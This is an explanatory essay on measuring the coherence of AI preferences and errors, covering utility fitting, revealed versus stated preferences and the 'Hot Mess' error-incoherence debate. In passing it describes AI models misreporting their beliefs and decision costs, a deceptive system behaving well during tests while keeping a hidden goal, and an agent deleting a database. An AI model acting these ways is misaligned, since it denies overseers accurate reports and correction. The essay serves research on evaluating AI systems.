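| 15 dollars for certain | 50% chance of 20 dollars, otherwise 10 |

The three choices don't form a cycle, so they pass a transitivity test. An independence test would compare the first choice with the choice between a 25% chance of 30 and a 50% chance of 20, but the agent never faced that choice. Yet no utility function fits all three choices. If we set the utility of 10 dollars to 0 and of 30 dollars to 1, the first choice requires $u(20) > 0.5$. The second requires $u(15) < 0.25$, but the third requires $u(15) > 0.5\,u(20)$, and therefore $u(15) > 0.25$.

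A joint test of the kind Andrews favours would detect this conflict but couldn't show which axiom was violated, because giving up either transitivity or independence would explain the choices.

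## How well one utility function predicts the choices

No utility function fits all three of those choices, but one may still fit most of an agent's choices. Researchers can fit a utility function to some of a language model's choices, then check how well it predicts the rest. An agent can do very well on this test without maximising expected utility.

### Fitting a utility to each outcome

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied this method to 18 open and five proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt gave a model two of these outcomes and required it to answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order.

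They fitted the answers with a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies a little each time the agent considers it, following a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of picking $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

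where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If all the variances are equal, this is very close to the softmax rule behind alpha.

Suppose the two variances in every comparison add up to 1. If a language model picks a horse over a kayak 69% of the time, the horse's mean utility is 0.5 higher than the kayak's. If it picks an apartment over the horse 84% of the time, the apartment's mean is 1 higher than the horse's. The apartment's mean is then 1.5 higher than the kayak's, so the model should pick the apartment over the kayak 93% of the time. We can check this prediction because we haven't used that comparison in the fit.

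The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the 1,000 means and variances to 8,965 of these pairs, chosen to favour those whose utilities seemed close. They then tested the fit on other randomly drawn pairs. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the fit correctly predicts which outcome the language model picks more often.

This measure counts a prediction as correct if it identifies the option the model picks more often, regardless of the margin. A prediction that the model would pick the apartment over the kayak 93% of the time would count as correct even if the model did so only 55% of the time. Random pairs also include many that are easy to predict, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth versus receiving a horse.

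| | Coin-flip answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Average share of answers for the preferred outcome | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Log probability that three outcomes form a cycle | −0.484 | −1.61 |

Across the language models, held-out accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation 0.76). Cycles also became rarer. Mazeika and colleagues put the probability of a cycle below 1% for the largest models, but this is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's log probability of −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the logarithm is to base 10 and higher with the other usual bases.

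### Why a perfect fit doesn't require expected utility

One utility function can predict an agent's choices perfectly even if the agent makes the Allais choices. Suppose an agent always ranks the four options A, B, D, C, from best to worst. It picks A over B and D over C, which no expected-utility maximiser can do. Yet utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, in that order, predict all six pairwise choices correctly. This is possible because the fit gives each lottery its own utility without tying it to the utilities of the lottery's prizes. High held-out accuracy is therefore evidence of a stable ranking, which many agents that violate independence also have.

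Mazeika and colleagues therefore tested expected utility separately. They fitted a utility $U(L)$ to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes,

$$\text{error} = \left|\, U(L) - \sum_k p_k\, U(O_k) \,\right|.$$

Suppose the fitted utility is −1 for 0 dollars and 0.6 for 100 dollars. A coin flip between them should have a utility of −0.2, the average of the two. If the coin flip's fitted utility is 0.1, the error is 0.3.

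Models with higher MMLU scores came closer to expected utility, with a correlation of −0.87 between score and average error. The error also fell as scores rose when the prompt described an uncertain event, such as an election, and left the model to judge the probabilities. But even the best models' average error was around 0.3 or more, on a scale where most utilities lay between −3 and 3.

The size of this error is hard to interpret because the two sides of the comparison are scaled differently. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory derives the distance between two utilities from choices between lotteries, while Thurstone's model derives it from how often the agent chooses differently when given the same options again. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore fail the test if its mistakes don't follow the pattern Thurstone's model assumes.

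For example, suppose an agent values every dollar equally, and so is indifferent between 50 dollars and a coin flip between 0 and 100. It picks 50 dollars over nothing 97.7% of the time, because offers of nothing are easy to spot, but picks 100 dollars over 50 only 84.1% of the time. With variances that add up to 1, the fitted utilities of 0, 50 and 100 dollars are 0, 2 and 3. The expected utility of the coin flip is then 1.5, but its fitted utility is 2 because the agent is indifferent between the flip and 50 dollars. The test therefore records an error of 0.5, even though the agent's preferences satisfy expected utility exactly.

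### Objections to the forced choices

Critics object that a forced choice produces an answer even when the respondent rejects the question or has no view. Mazeika and colleagues reply that such answers wouldn't fit a utility function, and the coin-flip results support this reply. They also varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and in one test placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. The rankings are therefore unlikely to be accidents of wording, but these checks don't show that the models would make the same choices outside a questionnaire, because every variant was a hypothetical question with two answers.

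The prompt is also ambiguous about what the model is comparing. It describes the two options as observations about the world and asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer. A model could treat this as a choice between two pieces of news, whose value depends on what it already believes. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model that thinks cancer has already been cured may give that outcome a low utility, but they report little distortion in practice.

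This ambiguity matters most for the paper's best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people from each country,

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b.$$

If two countries have the same $a$, the numbers of people that give equal utility are in the ratio

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}.$$

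The exponential magnifies small differences. If $a$ is 0.5, a gap of 1.15 between the two values of $b$ gives a rate of ten to one. If a change of wording or a poor fit shifted one of those values by 0.3, the rate would become about 18 or 5.5 to one, depending on the direction. Held-out accuracy would barely change, because it depends mostly on the order of the utilities. Claims about exchange rates therefore need much stronger evidence than claims about rankings.

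### What averaging over the two orders can hide

A second dispute concerns language models that pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair of outcomes in both orders and average the answers, so a model that always picks "A" is recorded as split 50–50 between the two outcomes. They argue that always picking "A" is how some models express indifference. For instance, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between 3,000 dollars and a car, but it picked the same outcome in either order when the sum was 1,000 or 10,000 dollars. Averaging also improved accuracy on held-out choices across a wide range of models.

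Both findings would also appear if GPT-4o had a bias towards "A" that a strong enough preference could overcome. This matters because averaging the two orders could then hide a real preference. Suppose an agent would pick the car 73% of the time if position had no effect, which is log-odds of 1, and that listing the car first adds 5 to the log-odds while listing it second subtracts 5. The agent then picks the car 99.8% of the time when it comes first and 1.8% of the time when it comes second. The average is 51%, which is too close to 50% to tell from indifference with 20 answers. Averaging the log-odds (6 and −4) instead gives 1, which recovers the 73%. Buchanan and Foster's correction for position amounts to the same thing, but it requires exact probabilities or a great many answers.

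### Making an outcome better by degrees

An agent that prefers one outcome to another should normally also prefer an improved version of the first. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this idea to test Mazeika and colleagues' claims. They took 100 of the original outcomes and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each. Human reviewers corrected some of these seven-step ladders, and a second model checked that each step was an improvement.

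The researchers then compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and statement, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes the strict monotonicity test if the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

For some of the 16 configurations, the table shows how often the model picked the better of two versions when it compared them directly, the share of curves that passed, and the share of curves with a statistically significant trend along the ladder.

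| Model | Reasoning | Direct comparisons | Strict monotonicity | Significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | off | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | on | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
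| GPT-5.4 nano | on | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | off | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | on | 97.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Average of all 16 | | 97.3% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

On average, the AI models ranked the versions correctly 97.3% of the time when they saw them side by side, but only 59.5% of the curves rose without a dip. Choices were still easy to predict. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple model to 80% of the pairs, using only the step on the ladder and the comparison statement. They then compared held-out trials in which the AI model picked the ladder outcome with held-out trials in which it didn't. The fitted model gave the higher probability to the trial with the ladder pick in 91.8% of these comparisons on average, against 66.4% after they shuffled the steps.

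Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent language models are, and that coherence doesn't grow with scale. In the GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model scored higher than the largest, whether reasoning was on or off. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5's. Without reasoning, scores averaged 68% for outcomes about life and species and 38% for outcomes about personal freedom.

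Strict monotonicity is a severe test, however, and a dip doesn't always contradict a single utility function. Thurstone's model allows dips when the agent's judgements of a higher step vary more than its judgements of a lower one. Suppose a comparison statement has mean 0, and two neighbouring steps have means of 1 and 1.2. If the variances are 0.5 for the statement, 0.5 for the lower step and 1.75 for the higher one, the lower step beats the statement 84% of the time and the higher step only 79%, even though the higher step beats the lower one 55% of the time. Larger reversals are harder to explain this way, and Ajayi and colleagues note that win rates were usually near 0 or 1, but the headline score counts a fall of two percentage points the same as a fall of 90.

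The test is also lenient in that a flat curve passes. An agent that ignored the ladder and judged only the comparison statement could score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest strict monotonicity of all 16 configurations and the lowest share of significant trends, and its average curve is notably flat. Some of that flatness may be legitimate, since a statement about saving lives could reasonably beat all seven versions of a smaller benefit. But we can't tell from the score whether Opus has more coherent values or whether small improvements change its answers less often.

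### Preferred outcomes that don't act as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a fitted ranking predicts anything beyond more answers of the same kind. They first repeated the fitting procedure with seven recent language models and four sets of outcomes: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals, and political policies. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 over the 28 fits, and the lowest was 0.889. The utilities were also sensible, in that saving more members of a group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

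In the second experiment, the models wrote essays, summarised grant proposals, reported on technical incidents and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The two prompts for each pair of entries differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes.

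If the rankings worked as incentives, the entries written for high-ranked outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the non-tied comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

A null result could mean that the models couldn't improve their writing, or that the judges couldn't detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by changing other parts of the prompt.

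| First prompt | Second prompt | First entry wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urges the model to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models wrote better essays when the prompt urged them to, and the judges detected the improvement. The result for harmful outcomes shows that the text about the sponsor could also affect quality. A larger utility gap between the two outcomes didn't reliably increase the advantage of the high-ranked one, and letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

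The experiment can rule out a large effect but not a small one. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, and the interval for the rest extends to 53.6%. It also doesn't show why the incentive failed. An expected-utility maximiser would put in extra effort if

$$\Delta p \cdot v > c,$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much the effort raises its chance of winning, $v$ is the utility it would gain from the sponsor's funding, and $c$ is the cost of the effort. The models may not care about the outcomes, so that $v$ is close to zero. But they may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, in which case $\Delta p$ is zero for any real outcome, and an agent with strong preferences would behave in the same way.

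Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a troubling ranking isn't necessarily a safety concern. That seems right for the quality of a model's writing, but other behaviour may follow the ranking more closely. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The rankings seem to predict behaviour best when it is a choice or a recommendation. The ranking of an agent that picks suppliers or allocates grants could therefore matter, even if the agent doesn't work harder for outcomes it prefers.

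### Whether stated beliefs explain choices

When an agent has to judge probabilities for itself, its choices alone aren't enough to separate its beliefs from its utilities. A tester can ask a language model for its probabilities directly, but the model may not act on the numbers it gives. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) presents a way to check this without knowing the model's utilities.

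Four language model configurations received patient descriptions for four conditions, including heart disease and diabetes. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

If the stated probability $p$ includes everything the model knows about the patient's condition $\theta$, then its decision $a$ should tell us nothing more about $\theta$:

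$$P(\theta \mid p, a) = P(\theta \mid p).$$

Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses half of them. If 50% of those it diagnoses turn out to have the disease, compared with 10% of the others, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. No utility function can explain this, because an agent that actually believed every patient had a 30% chance could not tell which were more likely to have the disease.

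The second condition is that as $p$ rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues proved that choices satisfy both conditions exactly when they could come from an agent that holds the stated beliefs and approximately maximises some expected utility. Many kinds of agents count as approximate maximisers, including those that follow the softmax rule.

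All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the first test, though often by a small margin. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 or 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline and one failed. The stated probabilities were therefore useful but incomplete guides to how these models decided. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by inferring a hidden belief from a model's choices. It assumes that the model acts more or less reliably once this belief passes a threshold, and finds that this simple description fits the choices well.

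Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model holds the beliefs it states. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Once a tester has a model's stated probabilities, its decisions reveal how it weighs different errors. If a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$ and a missed illness costs $c_{FN}$, an expected-utility maximiser that can't defer should diagnose the illness when

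$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

An agent that treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose anyone with more than a 20% chance of being ill. If it tells users that it uses this ratio but diagnoses only patients with more than a 50% chance, it is in fact treating the two errors as equally bad.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues estimated such costs, along with a cost of deferring, for the same models and medical tasks by fitting a softmax rule to the models' decisions. They then counted how often each model chose the action that was best under its own stated probabilities and fitted costs. The models were substantially but imperfectly consistent by this measure. When the researchers asked the models what costs they used, all of them struggled to describe the ones that explained their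 decisions. The fitted costs predicted the models' actions much better than the stated ones.

The fitted costs depend on the stated probabilities, which the earlier tests showed to be incomplete. If a model's stated probability of illness is 30% but it acts as if the probability were 50%, the fit will overstate the weight it gives to missing an illness. Yamin and colleagues tried other ways of asking for probabilities and added noise to the answers, and the results did not change significantly.

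The models also had trouble weighting outcomes as the prompt specified. A hospital that tells a model to treat a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm could get consistent decisions that reflect a different ratio. The hospital would have to estimate the ratio from the model's decisions to detect this, because the model's description of its priorities is unreliable.

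## Random error, systematic error and lost value

A hospital might set a target for an AI system by deciding that a missed illness counts ten times as much as a false alarm. We can then measure how much value the hospital loses through the system's decisions, which no consistency test can do. We can also separate the mistakes the system makes every time from those it makes only sometimes.

### Lost value

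Lost value is the expected utility an agent forgoes by choosing as it does. If it picks option $a$ from menu $M$, then

$$\text{lost value}(a) = \max_{b \in M} EU(b) - EU(a).$$

Suppose a hospital assigns a utility of −1 to a false alarm, −10 to a missed illness and 0 to a correct decision, and a patient has a 30% chance of heart disease. Diagnosing the disease has an expected utility of 0.7 × −1 = −0.7, and ruling it out has an expected utility of 0.3 × −10 = −3. A system that rules it out loses 2.3, equivalent to 2.3 false alarms. For a patient with an 8% chance, diagnosing has an expected utility of −0.92 and ruling out has −0.80, so a system that diagnoses this patient also chooses wrongly but loses only 0.12.

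To compute these figures, we need the hospital's utilities, the probability of disease and a full list of the options, because leaving one out can hide a loss. If a blood test would show whether the first patient has the disease but reduce utility by 0.2, diagnosing the disease without the test loses 0.5 compared with testing, and ruling it out loses 2.8.

The lost value also depends on whose probabilities we use. If a system thinks the first patient has only a 5% chance of disease and rules the disease out, it loses nothing by its own probabilities, because the expected penalty is 0.5, compared with 0.95 for not ruling it out. By the correct probability of 30%, it loses 2.3. The first figure measures only the error in the decision, while the second also includes the effect of the mistaken belief. Neither depends on whether this patient turns out to be ill.

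### Losses over many steps

When an agent makes a series of decisions, the value of each one depends on what it does next. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define lost value for such cases. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly from then on. An action is "perfectly rational" if it has the highest $Q^*$ in the environment where the agent will work, and the "rational value loss" of any other action is

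$$\max_b Q^*(s,b) - Q^*(s,a).$$

In Cliff Walking, a standard test game, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each move scores −1, and stepping off the cliff scores −100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route takes 13 moves, so the best first move has a $Q^*$ of −13. Stepping straight off the cliff has a $Q^*$ of −113, a loss of 100. A step away from the goal loses 2, one for the wasted move and one for the move that undoes it.

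The "expected rational value risk" is the sum of the expected losses over all $H$ steps of a task. Each loss assumes perfect play afterwards, so no loss is counted twice, and the total is the reward the agent forgoes compared with a perfect agent. Qian and colleagues note that an agent can be rational relative to its own beliefs and still choose badly. They choose to judge it by the true environment rather than by those beliefs.

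Developers rarely know that environment in advance, so Qian and colleagues also average the losses over training. They call the difference between the two figures the "rational risk gap" and split it into two parts. The extrinsic part comes from differences between the training environment and the real one, and the intrinsic part from how well the algorithm generalises from a limited number of training episodes.

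They prove an upper limit for each. The extrinsic part is at most

$$L_s H \, W_1(p_0^\dagger, p_0) + H^2 L_s (L_p + 1)\, W_1(p^\dagger, p).$$

Here $p_0$ describes where episodes start, $p$ describes how actions change the state, and the dagger marks the real environment. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. $L_s$ limits how sharply values differ between nearby states, and $L_p$ limits how far a change in the environment's rules shifts the states the agent reaches. Because of the $H^2$, doubling the length of a task can quadruple the loss from changed rules.

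With probability at least $1-\delta$, the intrinsic part is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \hat{\mathfrak{R}}_h + H L_\Pi \sqrt{2 \log |\mathcal{A}|} + 3H^2 \sqrt{\frac{\log(4H/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

$|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, $T$ is the number of training episodes, and $L_\Pi$ limits how much a change in the agent's behaviour alters the states it visits. $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_h$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the value functions being considered could fit pure noise. More training shrinks the last term but not the second, so the formula never guarantees a gap of zero, even if the training environment is exactly right.

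The limit on the whole gap is twice the sum of these two. For a task of 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, 10,000 training episodes and a $\delta$ of 0.05, the last term alone contributes about 1,270, although an agent could lose at most 100 in reward. The formulas are therefore more useful for identifying what widens the gap than for predicting its size.

Qian and colleagues tested those predictions with a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to estimate $Q^*$. It played Cliff Walking and Taxi, a game about collecting and delivering passengers. The game replaced 10% of the agent's actions with random ones during training, but none in the final test. Penalising large weights, which limits the network's complexity, reduced the gap from 207 to 150 in Cliff Walking and from 35 to 15 in Taxi at the best of five penalty strengths. With five runs per setting, the first reduction is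 about four times its standard error and the second about twice, so the Taxi result is less certain. Varying the training environment also reduced the gap, while raising the share of random actions in training, up to 70%, widened it.

An agent with a smaller gap can still lose more. For example, an agent that loses 50 points in both training and use has a gap of 0, while one that loses 5 in training and 15 in use has a gap of 10, even though it loses less in both.

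When $Q^*$ is unknown, Qian and colleagues substitute the learning algorithm's estimate. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate then scores a perfect 0, however bad the estimates are. They allow for this by adding $2H\epsilon$ to their limit, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimates. Over 100 steps, estimates wrong by up to 1 point add 200 to the limit. Without the true values, the measure mostly shows whether the agent acts on its own estimates.

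### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Two systems can lose the same amount although one repeats a single mistake and the other makes different ones each time. To tell them apart, we can run each system many times on the same task. If $y$ is the target and $f$ is the result of one run, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{E[(f-y)^2]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(E[f]-y)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{E[(f-E[f])^2]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

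Bias is the distance from the average result to the target, and variance describes how widely the results scatter around their own average. Statisticians usually imagine retraining a model many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, keep one trained model and repeat the question, letting the random sampling and sometimes the worked examples in the prompt vary. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that is variance, added up over all questions $q$:

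$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_q \text{variance}(q)}{\sum_q \text{error}(q)}.$$

Suppose two AI systems control the heating in a room that should be at 20 degrees. Each system picks one of its two settings at random every morning.

| System | Settings | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19.8 or 20.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Second | 20 or 20.89 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

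The first system has a tenth of the second's error but twice its error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues designed the measure this way because they wanted to know what errors are like, separately from how large or frequent they are. High error-incoherence is therefore not evidence that a system performs badly.

Alpha also measures noise, but around utilities fitted to the agent's own choices rather than around an outside target.

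### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele and colleagues wanted to predict how very capable AI will fail. It might consistently pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, which would appear as bias, or it might be a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal, which would appear as variance. In the summer of 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family up to 32 billion parameters, all of which are now old. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

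| Task | Target |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU) | The correct answer |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench) | Code that passes every test |
| Questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals | The intended answer |
| Imitating an optimiser, with small models trained for the purpose | The lowest point of a mathematical function |

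On every task, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length or, on SWE-bench, the median number of actions. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

That comparison controls for question difficulty but doesn't establish that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors. Some wrong answers may only seem plausible after a long argument, and then the longer half would contain a wider variety of answers for any model. A model might also reason for longer when it is already undecided. With a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which is hard to explain if length itself is the cause.

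With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by about $E$, as theory predicts, and left the bias unchanged. If bias² and variance are both 0.20, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging can't correct an action that an agent has already taken and can't undo, such as deleting a file.

The results on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest fifth, with a lot of noise. In the optimiser task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so variance made up more of the remaining error. In a survey in the paper, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Hägele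 and colleagues summarise the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, except when the training goal was badly chosen. Part of a system's bias is the difference between what it does and what its training rewarded, and this may shrink as systems improve. The rest is the difference between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted, and there is no reason to expect a more capable system to correct that.

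### Objections to the ratio

In the best-known critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the paper's technical definition of incoherence has little to do with what people mean by the word. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, even though it is rarely wrong. A broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0 whenever that answer is wrong.

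Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the point about the broken model. On the first example, he replied that having such a system would be "a much better position to be in", because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between runs and over time. Low bias and a tiny error are both good, but the ratio doesn't include the error's size. In a comment on the critique, one of the authors suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The authors then revised their summary.

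Decision theorists would object to the name for another reason. An agent that always follows the circular pizza preferences has no variance, yet it violates transitivity every time. Conversely, an expected-utility maximiser that is indifferent between two hotels can pick one at random without violating any axiom. If the answer key lists only one of the hotels, the agent's answers vary and half of them count as errors. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random is the best strategy.

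RobertM also argues that the paper assumes away deceptive AI. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive system would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome, which counts as bias. We would classify the failure that way once it happened, but a system that behaved well throughout testing would make only ordinary mistakes during the tests. Testers could therefore record high error-incoherence and low bias even if the system had a stable hidden goal.

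They disagree about model size too. RobertM pointed out that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how we weigh the experiments, since two of the three settings, the survey and the optimiser task, show error-incoherence clearly rising with intelligence. But the survey records people's impressions, and the optimiser task uses small models built to imitate a simple algorithm, so neither is strong evidence about how language models' errors change with size.

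Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that the ratio can rise simply because a model gets better. They used the original study's code to score invented answers to a three-option question.

| A model's nine answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One correct, eight giving the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
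| Four correct, the rest split three to two between the wrong answers | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |

The first two models vary equally, since each departs from its usual answer once in nine attempts. The first scores eight times as high because its usual answer is correct, so it has no bias and its one error is due entirely to variance.

The main multiple-choice results use a logarithmic version of the split, but squared errors produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Its error is $2(1-p)$ and its variance is $2p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, is $p$, which is also the model's accuracy on that question.

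A similar effect appears when we combine results from several questions. For single-letter answers, Graham and colleagues show that the total ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to each question, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model gives the same wrong answer to one question ten times out of ten and gets another wrong four times out of ten. Its ratio is 4/14, or 0.29. A larger model that gets the first question wrong twice and the second once has a ratio of 3/3, or 1, although it changes its answer less often.

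Graham and colleagues then measured the inconsistency of the same models' answers in four other ways, such as how often two answers to one question disagree. On GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. By these measures, larger models are more consistent, even where error-incoherence rises with size.

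The finding on reasoning length is better supported. Across questions, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy, which by itself would tend to lower the ratio, yet the ratio rose. Within a question, longer and shorter answers were about equally accurate, so a higher ratio has to come mainly from more variation. Even RobertM says the paper could fairly have reported a result about task length.

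Variance also doesn't distinguish between failures that need different remedies. A coding agent might delete a database because it lost track of a warning it had read much earlier, because it never checked what the database contained, or because it gave too little weight to the damage. The ratio is the same for all three causes if the runs vary equally. We could test for the first cause by repeating the warning just before the decision, and for the second by prompting the agent to look for more information first. If the agent still deletes the database, it may be weighing outcomes badly.

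### Variation without contradiction

A model can also vary because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the answers. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times, and another language model grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a share $p_k$ of the answers takes position $k$, the score is the entropy

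$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when all 20 answers are compatible, and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. An 18–2 split has an entropy of 0.33, or about 1.4 effective positions.

The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, or 1.06 positions. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code scored 0.89, or 2.4 positions, and gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. Its accuracy on school mathematics had also fallen from 94% to 78%, so some of its contradictions may reflect lost ability.

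These results suggest that some of the inconsistency other studies find in standard models comes from the questions used in those studies. The results don't establish that standard models are coherent, because Graham and colleagues chose questions with clear-cut answers, and developers train standard models to answer many of those the same way every time.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) separates random from systematic error by checking a model's probabilities against a law of probability, which requires no answer key. If a model puts the chance of a storm at 30%, and the chance of a late flight at 80% in a storm and 10% otherwise, it should put the overall chance of a late flight at 31%. The study asks some questions in three wordings and checks whether the gap between the model's answer and the required figure persists. Gaps of 10, −4 and −6 points average zero, so they look like noise from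 rewording. Three gaps of 10 points indicate that the model's probabilities conflict. A noisy but coherent model scores about 0 on the measure of persistent incoherence.

### The cost of a fixed wrong goal

Suppose one diagnostic system treats false alarms and missed illnesses as equally bad, so it diagnoses anyone with more than a 50% chance of illness. Another follows the hospital in treating a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold is about 9%, but it does the opposite in a random 5% of cases. Both have the correct probability of illness for each patient, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

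| | Equal weights, no slips | Hospital's weights, 5% slips |
|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence (squared-error version) | 0 | 0.95 |
| Average lost value per patient | 0.92 | 0.23 |

The first system maximises expected utility perfectly but with the wrong weights, so it has no variance, would pass any test of the axioms, and would have an alpha as high as the data allow. The second would contradict itself in a long enough test and would have a lower alpha, but it loses the hospital only a quarter as much value.

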